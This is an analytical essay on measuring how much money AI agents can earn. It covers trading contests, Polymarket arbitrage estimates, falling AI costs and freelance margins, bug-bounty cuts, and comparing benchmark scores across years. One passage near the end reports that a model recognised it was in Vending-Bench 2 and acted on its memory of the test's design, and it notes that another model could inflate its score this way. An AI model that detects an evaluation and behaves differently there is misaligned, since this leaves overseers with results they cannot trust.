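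The losses are more informative than the wins, because bad trading habits can show up within weeks, whereas a small edge takes years to detect. If each result had been a fair coin toss, six or fewer profits out of 32 would occur less than once in 3,000 attempts. The true probability is higher, because the models were trading similar shares in the same weeks and could all be wrong together. But frequent trading and borrowed money both make large losses more likely, and Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, listed overtrading and bet size among the models' weaknesses.

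Rankings have also changed from one contest to another. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a live test that researchers in Hong Kong ran in 2026. After six weeks, Qwen was ahead by nearly 10%, but DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena's first season, had lost 15.1%, more than any other model. The two results do not contradict each other, because the versions, markets and dates all differed. They are also weak evidence about models released since.

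These contests mostly measure how well the models compete with all the other traders in the market, including professional firms with faster connections and much more data, rather than with each other. An account of $10,000 is too small to move the price of a large technology company's shares or a major cryptocurrency, so one model's trades barely affect what another can earn. As professional firms adopt better AI, the contests will become harder even if Nof1 keeps the rules the same.

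## Arbitrage profits on prediction markets

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade shares that pay out if a future event happens, such as an election victory or a rise in the price of bitcoin. Researchers can see every completed trade because Polymarket settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows the accounts, the price and the number of shares. Lopez-Lira and Tang, by contrast, could not see who else was trading on the headlines they gave to GPT-4. Polymarket accounts carry no names, and one person may own several, but researchers can still add up what each account made from one kind of trade and follow the profit per trade over time.

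### A locked-in profit of three cents

A YES share on Polymarket pays $1 if an outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. A NO share does the opposite. Suppose that YES shares on a football match cost $0.45 for a home win, $0.20 for a draw and $0.32 for an away win. A set of all three costs $0.97 and pays $1, because exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Buying the set therefore earns a profit of $0.03 whatever the result.

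The buyer has to get all three shares. The orders go through separately, and if the away share rises to $0.40 before the last order, the set costs $1.05 and is certain to lose five cents. The money is also tied up until the match ends. Earning three cents on 97 is an excellent return over one evening, but it would be a poor one on an election two years away.

Polymarket has a converter that removes the wait for some sets of shares. In the same match, a NO share in the home win and a NO share in the draw together pay $1 if the home team wins or the match is drawn, and $2 if the away team wins. One dollar in cash plus a YES share in the away win pays the same, so the converter lets traders swap the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share at any time. If the two NO shares together cost $1.28 and the away share sells for $0.30, the trader gets back $1.30 within seconds, keeps two cents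 and can use the same money again.

### $40 million or $291,000

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage in Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. The ledger does not label trades as arbitrage, so they had to infer it from what each account bought. They grouped each account's trades over about an hour and looked for combinations that cost less than their guaranteed payout. If a combination lacked a few unlikely outcomes, they estimated what the missing shares would have cost. About $17.3 million of the total came from buying NO shares in several outcomes of one event, $11.1 million from buying YES shares in the same way, and $10.6 million from trading the YES and NO shares of a single question.

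Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a stricter definition to the same twelve months and found $291,424 in arbitrage profits, less than 1% of the earlier figure. They counted a conversion only if the trader had acquired all the shares for it in roughly the previous ten seconds. They counted a set held until the result only if it was complete and the trader had assembled it within ten minutes.

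They also left out YES and NO pairs on a single question, because Polymarket keeps one list of orders for both. An offer to buy YES at $0.45 is automatically an offer to sell NO at $0.55. Leaving out these pairs explains only about a quarter of the difference between the two estimates, so the rules about timing and complete sets must explain most of the rest.

The time limit matters because a slow arbitrage is partly a bet. Suppose a trader buys YES for $0.50 and, forty minutes later, buys NO for $0.47. Under the broader definition, the three-cent profit counts as arbitrage. But for those forty minutes the trader held an ordinary bet that could have lost value, and if NO had risen to $0.55, the total would not have included the loss.

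Some professional traders do much the same, posting offers to buy both YES and NO and waiting for other people to accept. Blockworks Research's *A Game of Volatility* describes buying the two for a combined price of less than $1 as one of the main sources of professional profit in Polymarket's 15-minute markets. This profit partly compensates traders for the risk that only one of their offers will be accepted. The final balance in a money-earning test would include this income as well as the near-certain gains that Gebele and colleagues measured.

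Whether any account made the $900,000 that Suleyman's test requires depends on the definition used. Under the broader definition, three accounts each made more than that in a year, and the most profitable made $2.01 million. Under the stricter one, no account made enough, since the ten most profitable accounts together made roughly $815,000 between January 2024 and early 2026, about 75% of all converter profits.

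### A falling profit per conversion

Gebele and colleagues also tracked the median profit per conversion, the amount that half of conversions exceed. The last column of the table shows how many conversions it would take to make $900,000 at that profit.

| Period | Median profit per conversion | Conversions needed for $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | about $1.00 | 900,000 |
| Late 2024 and 2025 | about $0.20 | 4.5 million |
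| Early 2026 | about $0.08 | 11.25 million |

The median fell by 92% in less than two years. An agent earning $0.08 per conversion would have to make about 21 conversions a minute, day and night, to reach $900,000 within a year.

More traders took part over this period, and conversions that lost money became more common. Gebele and colleagues think that growing competition would explain both changes and the falling median, but they caution that the mix of markets and the number of shares on offer also changed. The median would also have fallen if traders had started to convert fewer shares at a time, even if the margin on each set had stayed the same. A trader who makes one cent per set earns $1.00 on 100 sets but $0.08 on eight.

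Total profit seems to have grown while the typical conversion became less profitable. Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million of arbitrage profit in all their data, of which $291,424 came from the twelve months to April 2025. Converter profits began in January 2024, so most of the remaining $827,000 or so presumably came after April 2025, when the median profit per conversion had fallen to about $0.20. Polymarket was growing quickly, with more events creating more opportunities and more traders sharing them.

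These totals leave out 75 conversions that made $381,748 for three accounts in seven minutes in December 2025. Gebele and colleagues suspect that somebody was moving money between related accounts. Including these conversions would raise the $1.12 million by about a third.

### Why the median can mislead

A median doesn't reflect rare, very large profits. If 99 conversions earn $0.08 each and the hundredth earns $500, the median is $0.08 but the average is $5.08. At that average, an agent would need only about 177,000 conversions to make $900,000. A few large losses could instead pull the average below the median.

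Actual arbitrage profits are very uneven. In Saguillo and colleagues' data, one account made $768,566 from 211 transactions, or about $3,640 each. Another made $537,960 from 4,533 transactions, or about $119 each. In the most extreme case, a trader made $58,983 on a single trade by buying both YES and NO for less than two cents each.

Polymarket profits in general are just as concentrated as arbitrage profits. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues examined 588 million trades of all kinds and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Traders who did well in one month tended to do slightly better in the next, but Akey and colleagues warn that the way they selected the sample may explain this.

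An agent's score would therefore depend mainly on whether it took the few valuable opportunities before its rivals did. The fall in the median from $1.00 to $0.08 shows that routine conversions became a poor way to make money, but the median is not a good measure of what the best trader could earn.

### Bots and the people they trade with

*Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, April 2026), written for the data company Dune, analyzes who trades in Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency markets, where people bet on whether a price will rise or fall within a set time. Bots had the largest share in the fastest markets.

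| Length of market | Bots' share of trading volume |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55% |
| 15 minutes | 62% |
| 1 hour | 45% |
| 4 hours or longer | 31% |

The 5-minute markets do not fit the pattern, probably because they were only a few weeks old. Armani points out that bots had had about six months to adapt to the 15-minute markets. If this explanation is right, new markets give slower traders a short period of weaker competition, much as a new product gives its inventor one.

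Armani counted an account as a bot if it made at least 1,000 trades and was active on at least ten days in a month. Most of these accounts could be running simple scripts with no language model, while an AI agent that spent an hour researching each bet and placed five a day would not be counted. AI agents do trade on Polymarket. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* gives the example of Polystrat, which trades around the clock for its human user. But Armani's percentages measure automation, which began long before language models, and cannot show how much of the competition comes from AI agents.

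The bots' profits come from other traders. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that a small group of bot-like accounts generated 75% of Polymarket's trading volume. The high-volume accounts made $131 million combined, and less active traders lost the same amount. These traders resemble the careless ones in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. If they stopped betting or let good agents bet for them, the bots would earn less even if no new bots arrived.

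Polymarket can also change what a bot earns by changing its rules. Until January 2026 it charged no trading fees. It then began charging traders who accept an existing offer, at first only in short-term cryptocurrency markets and some sports markets, and collected $23.7 million in 83 days. Traders who post offers don't pay the fee, and some receive a rebate. An agent that made money in December by accepting offers quickly could have lost money in January with the same trades.

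### Seven openings in 75 million snapshots

The ledger records only completed trades, so it does not show arbitrage that nobody took. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) looked for these missed opportunities in 75 million snapshots of the prices on offer, taken from 3,042 markets on 173 professional basketball games in February and March 2026. Their first search found 37 cases in which YES and NO on the same question could be bought together for less than $1 or sold together for more than $1. Thirty of these came after the game had ended, when active traders had withdrawn and only stale offers remained. The other seven were usable. A trader who put $100 into each of the seven would have made $210.19, mostly from one lopsided game.

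Cheng and colleagues checked each market only once every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they would have missed any opening that appeared and closed between two checks, and the true number is probably higher than the seven they found. The median duration they reported, 3.6 seconds, also mostly reflects how often they checked. They could rarely have caught anything as brief as the 7-millisecond openings between Chicago and New York.

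Some of the seven arbitrage openings may not have been real. Gebele and colleagues recorded Polymarket's live data feed for a week and found that the YES and NO offers mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated glitches among 308 million messages. Such a glitch can look like an arbitrage opening. Cheng and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by treating updates within half a second of each other as simultaneous, but this may not have removed all of them.

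Arbitrage opportunities between related markets were more common. For example, a trader can bet in one market that the favourite will win and in another that the underdog will either win or lose by only one point. At least one of these bets must pay $1, so the pair should cost at least $1. Cheng and colleagues found 290 cases in which the pair cost less, mostly near the end of games, when a single basket can change the odds sharply. The median return was about 1%. In 77% of cases, there were too few shares on offer for a trader to spend $100. A trader who spent up to $100 on each of the 290 cases would have made only $559.59 in total.

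Without the $100 limit, the two kinds of opening would have yielded about $6,450 in the month. At that rate, an agent that caught every one would need nearly 12 years to make $900,000. Even a perfect trader could not earn much from these games, because so few shares were offered at the wrong price. An agent could also trade in other sports and in politics, and a faster one might find openings that Cheng and colleagues missed.

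### Openings that last longer

Some arbitrage opportunities survive because closing them ties up money, one of the limits to arbitrage described by Shleifer and Vishny. Polymarket's converter works only for NO shares, so a trader who finds a set of YES shares that is too cheap must hold it until the result. In their sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 opportunities in the direction without a converter and only 36 in the other. This comparison cannot prove that the converter caused the difference, but it is consistent with traders correcting mispricings more readily when they get their money back at once. A patient agent could take the remaining opportunities, though each would lock up part of its $100,000 for days or months.

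Other arbitrage opportunities last because they are hard to find. Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, analysed the rules of more than 255,000 Polymarket contracts and identified 1.9 million logical relations between them. For example, one contract might pay out if a candidate wins a state, and another if the candidate wins it by more than five points. The second outcome can never be more likely than the first. They then replayed past offers to simulate a trader who exploited all prices that violated these relations and reused the money as each contract paid out. After fees, this trader earned 3.5% a week without risk.

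If that rate continued as the money grew, $100,000 would become $1 million in about 67 weeks. This is far more promising than the basketball results, but the simulated trader always gets every share on offer, and a real agent would lose some to rivals. The rate of return would also fall as the agent grew richer, unless the supply of mispriced shares grew too.

Shi and colleagues found that arbitrage opportunities lasted longer and attracted fewer traders where the relations between markets were harder to discover and the trades harder to carry out. Better language models could help traders discover these relations. Saguillo and colleagues had a small DeepSeek model compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 American elections. It marked 1,576 pairs as logically linked, but after further checks, including manual review, only 13 offered the kind of arbitrage they were looking for. A trader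 whose model read the rules more accurately would waste less effort on false leads and could find opportunities that rivals had missed.

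## Falling AI prices and the margins on services sold by agents

An agent can also make money by selling a service, such as translating documents or designing logos. Its main cost may then be the AI, which gets much cheaper every year. Cheaper AI raises the agent's profit at first, but it also lowers rivals' costs, and once they compete on price, most of the saving goes to customers.

### From $18 a job to four cents

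Suppose a shop pays $20 to have a product page translated. Human translators set that price, and few of them would work for much less. An agent that can do the job with $2 of AI keeps $18. If the AI cost falls to $0.40 while its rivals are still human, the agent keeps $19.60.

Then other agents with the same costs enter the market and undercut the price until it is 10% above cost. The last column of the table shows how many jobs it takes to earn $900,000, the gain that Suleyman's test requires.

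| Rivals | AI cost per job | Price | Margin | Jobs needed for $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $2.00 | $20.00 | $18.00 | 50,000 |
| Human | $0.40 | $20.00 | $19.60 | about 46,000 |
| Other agents | $2.00 | $2.20 | $0.20 | 4.5 million |
| Other agents | $0.40 | $0.44 | $0.04 | 22.5 million |

The translations are equally good in every row, and a test that valued each one at its old price of $20 would show no change. But the business becomes much harder to run. In the first row, the agent's starting $100,000 covers the AI for all 50,000 jobs. In the last two rows, the agent needs $9 million of AI, so it has to keep spending its revenue on more AI, and a few late payments could stop it. To finish 22.5 million jobs within a year, it would have to complete about 43 a minute, day and night.

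The 10% is an assumption, and margins do not always shrink when costs fall. In the earlier Cournot example, if all four sellers' unit costs fell from $20 to $10, the price would fall by only $8, so each seller's margin would rise from $16 to $18. Cheaper AI reduces margins mainly when it brings in new sellers or when customers choose the cheapest offer.

Lower prices also attract more work. At $0.44 a page, a shop might translate its whole catalogue into ten languages. But to earn its $900,000, the agent would need 450 times as many jobs as it needed at the start.

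### How fast AI gets cheaper

According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on that test. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. These figures are now rather old, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

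The fall in price per token also overstates the saving, because newer models often use far more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, the fall from $2 to $0.40 in the translation example would take eight months to a year.

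Part of the decline came from competition between AI companies. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this part by looking separately at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so they tend to sell for little more than the cost of the computing they use. On the science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones. On competition mathematics, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7. The differences suggest that AI companies' margins were shrinking too, although the estimates are imprecise. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the open-weight figures, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used this estimate in October 2026.

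Prices fell fastest for the hardest work. The price of a given score on the science questions fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold a year among the lowest-scoring ones. A service that only the newest models can perform may therefore be the most profitable to sell at first, but rivals may also be able to offer it at a small fraction of the cost sooner than they could other services.

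More recent figures show a slower decline, but they track the price of a class of models rather than the price of a fixed level of performance. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle class. This year's cheap models are much better than those of two years ago, so the price of the same performance probably fell faster. Du found no steady decline for flagship models. Many of them are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost about 31 times as much on average as non-reasoning models.

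### The rising bill for the best models

Costs have not fallen for an agent that always uses the best model available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the price of computation falls. If that price falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result still costs ten times as much.

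Translating a product page takes a fixed level of skill, so the translation agent can keep using last year's model and has no reason to let its $2 bill rise at these rates. If it did, the bill would reach between $6 and $36 after a year, and the higher figure is more than the customer pays. Other work, such as trading and security research, depends on being better than rivals. A security researcher has to find a flaw that everyone else's software has missed. Agents in those markets may have to pay for the newest models just to stay competitive, so their costs can rise while their revenue falls.

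### Freelance work since ChatGPT

Freelance websites are a good place to see whether service prices have fallen with AI prices. Most sellers are people, but many now use AI, and clients can use it instead of hiring anyone.

Clients of Upwork, one of the largest of these websites, spent $914 million on it in the third quarter of 2026 (Upwork, 2026), about 10% less than the $1.02 billion they spent a year earlier (Quartr, *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, 2026). Spending per contract rose 9% to a record. Together, these figures imply about 18% fewer contracts.

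The record may reflect the loss of small jobs rather than higher prices for the same work. If a website has one contract for $50 and another for $1,000, the average is $525. If the small job disappears, the average rises to $1,000 although nobody has changed a price. Small jobs seem to be disappearing. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that AI was taking over simple assignments faster than Upwork had expected.

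GigRadar (2026), a company that sells tools to people who bid for Upwork jobs, compared fixed-price jobs under $500 in the first and second quarters of 2026. Demand fell by 12.9%, from 168,593 jobs to 146,860, but prices hardly changed in that time. The median went from $74.90 to $74.62, and the prices of cheaper and more expensive jobs within the group also stayed about the same.

One likely reason is that a client who can get a blog post from a chatbot for a few cents stops posting jobs that offer freelancers $2 for one. An agent selling the same service would then lose its customer to the AI it runs on, even if no rival agent undercut it.

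Prices did seem to fall in generative AI and creative production, a growing category of freelance work. In its *Future Workforce Index*, Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers started 90% more contracts in this category than a year earlier but earned 13% less per contract, so their total earnings from it rose by about 65%. This is a mild version of the translation example, with more jobs but less money for each. But clients may also have ordered smaller jobs, in which case the 13% overstates the fall in prices.

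*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) gives examples of falling prices for the same job, drawn from interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One said that designers he knew had an unwritten rule never to make a logo for less than $5, and that people now made them for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design websites and AI. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said. Another freelancer described clients who offered less on the grounds that they could do the job with AI, which a client can say without having tried it.

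Hasan calls this pattern an adoption bind. Each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead, but rivals and clients have the same tools, so the time saved ends up lowering the price. Only three of the 30 freelancers interviewed directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. The interviews show one way prices can fall, but they don't measure how often this happens.

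In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, and ranked each kind of work by the share of it that a language model could speed up. After the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in translation, the most exposed kind of work, won about 7% fewer contracts relative to those in work that AI did not affect.

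Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. The more expensive half won more contracts than the cheaper half, but in the last year of the data this lead shrank by about 8% more in translation than in unexposed work. One freelancer's rate typically varied by about $8 an hour over the whole period, while rates differed by about $46 between freelancers. Clients of translators therefore seem to have saved money mainly by hiring someone cheaper.

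The evidence for this shift is only moderately strong. When Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among kinds of work, they got a shift at least as large in about 12% of trials. The scores also count only what a language model could do by itself. Graphic design scores zero and most software development scores close to zero, which looks badly out of date now that AI draws logos and writes whole programs. If AI took work from designers too, the comparison with "unexposed" work understates AI's effect.

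Older studies also found clearer changes in demand than in price. Demirci and colleagues, whom Hasan cites, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs on one large website fell 21% relative to posts for more manual work. The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs* notes that pay rose slightly at the same time, and that one of the researchers, Xinrong Zhu, suspected AI was mainly replacing short, simple jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which some writers and translators left the market but the amount of work fell faster, so those who stayed faced more competition for each job.

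### Rewards for reporting software flaws

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. AI has made real flaws much easier to find, but it has also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist.

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, made the clearest price cut. From 27 July 2026, it cut its public rewards for reporting security flaws by at least half at every level of severity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub used to pay $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, and now pays $10,000. To earn $900,000, an agent would now have to find 90 critical flaws, up from 45 or fewer.

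GitHub made this cut to reduce the number of poor reports, each of which takes someone time to check. It was not responding to price competition between sellers, since nobody had offered to report the same flaws for less. Skilled agents will therefore earn less partly because unskilled ones have started submitting reports too. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost its rivals money in CEO Arena while losing money itself.

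Google lowered its standard rewards for reporting flaws in its Chrome browser, but SecurityWeek reports that it raised the top reward for Android from $1 million to $1.5 million and gave priority to kinds of flaw that are hard for AI tools to spot. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explained a similar choice in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to pay for original research rather than for results that free tools or its own staff could already produce.

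The total on offer in bug bounties has not necessarily shrunk. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). An agent that can find only routine flaws might earn less even as a more capable agent earns more.

Other organisations stopped paying for reports or stopped accepting them. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that the project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its paid rewards in January 2026 and that the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April. Keverenge's (2026) *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* explains that in October Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source programme, after a sharp rise in automated reports. Google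 considered many of these invalid.

When a bug bounty programme closes, an agent can suddenly lose its income from it, but the closure doesn't show that the flaws have become less valuable. curl stopped paying for reports because sorting the good ones from the bad became too much work, and its users still benefit when somebody finds a real flaw.

Some rewards have stayed high. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company still offered up to $80,000 in 2025 and that its average monthly payout was about the same as in 2024. Those figures predate the changes at GitHub, Google and the others, so they may not be a good guide to 2026.

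### Agents that seem to spend more than they win

In the translation example, competition leaves every agent with at least a small profit, but real competition can be harsher. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes Ante, an online arena where outside developers enter agents in repeated rounds of a game. The agents compete for rewards by using hints to make guesses. By July 2026, they had completed more than 128,000 rounds. Some agents appeared to spend more than they could realistically win back when Ante's operator estimated their computing costs at standard retail prices.

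The operator wrote this account itself and does not give the number of such agents or the size of their losses. It also warns that retail prices may greatly overstate what the developers paid. Some may have had free credits or run a model on their own machines. A developer with a monthly subscription pays almost nothing for one more round, as long as the agent stays within the subscription's limits.

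Suppose an agent wins $300 in a month and uses computing that would cost $500 at retail prices. Its developer appears to have lost $200, but if the agent ran on a $200 subscription, the developer made $100. Designers of a money-earning test have to decide in advance how to count the cost of the AI, because the same play could produce either figure.

Cheap computing also lets some agents undercut rivals that pay full price. If an agent can translate a page for $0.10 because its owner has a subscription to use up, it can charge less than the $0.40 its rivals pay for computing and still make a profit. The price of a service could then settle below the retail cost of the AI needed to provide it. Ante's operator adds that some developers may care more about testing their agents, collecting data or getting noticed than about prizes. Such developers might operate at a loss for a long time, so rivals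 that need a profit could not count on them to leave.

### Why some services stay expensive

The strongest objection to the translation example is that customers also pay for reliability. Suppose an error in a translated contract costs the customer $1,000, and that unknown agents make such an error in one job out of 100, while a seller with a long record does so in one job out of 200. Hiring the trusted seller saves the customer $5 a job on average, so that seller can charge up to $5.44 when the others charge $0.44. If the AI costs $0.40 a job, the trusted seller's margin is $5.04, and it needs about 179,000 jobs to earn $900,000, rather than the 22.5 million needed at the others' margin of $0.04. A seller that could be held liable for the $1,000 might charge even more, though it would have to pay for its errors.

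GitHub's new rewards include such a premium. For a critical flaw, it pays $30,000 or more to researchers it has invited to its private tier and $10,000 to anyone else. The invited researchers also get faster answers and closer contact with its engineers. Part of the difference probably reflects better research, but GitHub also saves time when it can trust a report.

More complex work has kept its price too. In Upwork's index, freelancers who did complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier. In established professions where experts had added AI to their work, the volume of work grew by 72% and earnings by 22%. Upwork has an interest in good news about freelancing, but one of Hasan's interviewees gave a plausible reason for these gains. He said clients often build 60 to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it.

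Access to customers also supports high prices, but the money may go to whoever controls that access. Upwork's third-quarter revenue was $186 million, about 20% of what clients spent. A 20% charge on a $0.44 translation would be nearly nine cents, more than twice the agent's margin. The agent would have to raise its price or find customers elsewhere.

A new agent would start without a reputation or customers, but reputation may be losing some of its value. Siddiq and Zhang found that, after ChatGPT's release, a freelancer's ratings and past feedback became about 3% less important for winning work in translation, relative to work that AI did not affect. They think clients now expect AI to bring cheap freelancers' work closer to the standard of the best. The trusted translator's reputation would also lose value if everyone's AI improved. If unknown agents made an expensive error in only one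 job out of 1,000 and the trusted seller in one out of 2,000, the trusted seller could charge only $0.50 more than the others, even though it would be far more accurate than before.

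## Comparing money-earning results across years

Suppose that agent A makes a profit of $50,000 in year 1. In year 2, the tester runs A again without changing it, and it makes only $10,000. A newer agent, B, makes $40,000 that year. B earns four times as much as A in the same market, but it would look worse than A if the tester compared its profit only with A's profit from year 1.

If E(agent, market) again stands for an agent's average profit, the fall splits into two parts:

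E(B, 2) − E(A, 1) = [E(B, 2) − E(A, 2)] + [E(A, 2) − E(A, 1)]

−10 = 30 − 40 (in thousands of dollars)

B made $30,000 more than A in year 2's market, which measures how much better B is, while the $40,000 drop in A's earnings from the year before measures how much harder the market became. The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts E(A, 2), A's earnings in year 2. Testers usually don't have that number, and they can get it only by keeping A and running it again in year 2.

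Running B in year 1's market would split the same fall differently. Nobody can do this in a live market, but it is easy in a simulation. Suppose B makes $90,000 there:

E(B, 2) − E(A, 1) = [E(B, 1) − E(A, 1)] + [E(B, 2) − E(B, 1)]

−10 = 40 − 50

B's advantage over A is now $40,000 instead of $30,000, and both figures are correct. Price indexes have the same problem. If people switch from beef to chicken when beef gets more expensive, prices have risen more for the basket they used to buy than for the one they buy now. A common compromise is to average the two answers, which here gives a $35,000 gain from the better agent and a $45,000 loss from the market.

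In the four-seller Cournot market described earlier, the value of an improvement depends on rivals' costs. Cutting a seller's unit cost from $20 to $10 adds $320 to its daily profit if its rivals stay at $20, but only $224 if they have already reached $10. The saving per unit is the same, but the seller sells fewer units when its rivals' costs are lower.

Ratios also work in simple cases. In year 2, B earned four times as much as A, and A earned a fifth of what it had before, so B's score was 0.8 times A's old one. But if A had lost $5,000 in year 2, the ratio of B's profit to A's would be −8, which has no meaningful interpretation. The difference of $45,000 would still make sense, so differences are safer for comparing businesses that may lose money.

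### Markets that stay the same

In a fixed-market test, any difference between years beyond luck comes from the agent. Andon Labs ranks 63 models on its Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, and the straight line it fits through the record-setting models rises by about $822 a month. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,515. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

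This is good evidence that the best models have become better at running the simulated machine. But a line through record-holders can only go up, and it leaves out newer models that did worse than older ones. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, for example, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422, according to Andon Labs. Some gaps between neighbouring models are also too small to show which did better. Opus 5 finished $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the margins of error on the leaderboard are $2,094 for one and $1,181 for the other.

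The scores can be compared with a fixed benchmark, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy would earn, which Epoch AI puts at roughly $63,000 a year. Gemini 4 Carbon made about 26% of that. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would reach $63,000 in a little under five years. The $63,000 is calculated from a good strategy making about $206 a day for 302 days, and nobody has run the simulated machine for a year to check it.

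If a test subtracts AI fees from earnings, its results depend on outside AI prices even when its simulated market is fixed. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 in a simulated year, and Astra made about $1,090 more. But the year cost $810 in AI fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so subtracting fees reduces Astra's lead to about $380. If AI prices fell tenfold, the lead after fees would be about $1,020, although neither model had changed. To compare results across years, a tester has to calculate every year's AI costs at the same prices or report them separately.

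A test can also become less reliable as it gets better known. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was in Vending-Bench 2 and remembered from the published paper that each product had a set price sensitivity and a base level of sales. 新智元 reports that the model suspected a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were part of the test. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It came twelfth with $9,628, a result Andon Labs attributes only partly to its caution. Another model might use the same knowledge to set better prices, and its score would then overstate how well it could run an unfamiliar business.

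Vending-Bench 2 has rivals only when agents play in the Arena, where the rivals change from one round to the next. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bazaar, a simulation whose rivals react but never improve. In each round, one AI seller and three scripted sellers compete for 24 customers. Each seller offers each customer a product and a price, and the customer takes the best offer. Each scripted seller always sells the same product. It raises its margin by $0.50 to $1.50 after winning a customer and lowers it by $0.25 to $0.75 after losing one, but never below $1. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers change what they want without telling the sellers.

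Ahmed and colleagues ran nearly every model ten times against the same customers and scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most, $2,976. They also ran two simple learning programs that are not language models. The better one, based on a 1933 method called Thompson sampling, made $1,426 and outearned nine of the 21 combinations of model and settings. Such a program makes a good reference agent because anyone will still be able to run it in ten years at almost no cost.

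GPT-5.4 made $266 with its reasoning turned off and $1,936 with it set to high. Someone who compared the first figure with another model's best result from a year later could mistake the effect of the settings for progress.

Bazaar also compares each agent's profit with the maximum it could have made if it had known what every customer wanted. The best model made less than a third of that maximum. The maximum depends partly on the agent, because when a strong agent wins more customers, the scripts cut their prices. Ahmed and colleagues therefore calculate a second maximum from the typical competition across all the models they tested. To compare results over several years, they would have to keep that level of competition fixed instead of updating it for each new model.

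As real markets change, a simulated market that stays the same resembles them less and less. In 2030, Bazaar's scripts will still adjust their margins by the same simple rule, even if real shops are using agents as good as the one being tested. An agent could then make $60,000 a year from the simulated vending machine while real operators, all using that same agent, made almost nothing.

Testers can update the market every few years, but each new version starts a new series of scores. For example, they cannot directly compare a balance from the original Vending-Bench with one from Vending-Bench 2. They could link the two series by running a few of the same agents in both versions.

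### Old jobs at old prices

A tester can also collect jobs that people have already paid for and score an agent by what the jobs it completes cost at the time. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. That total is what the work cost when people did it, and an agent that completes every job is not paid. This differs from Suleyman's test, despite the paper's similar-sounding subtitle about whether language models can earn $1 million from freelance software engineering.

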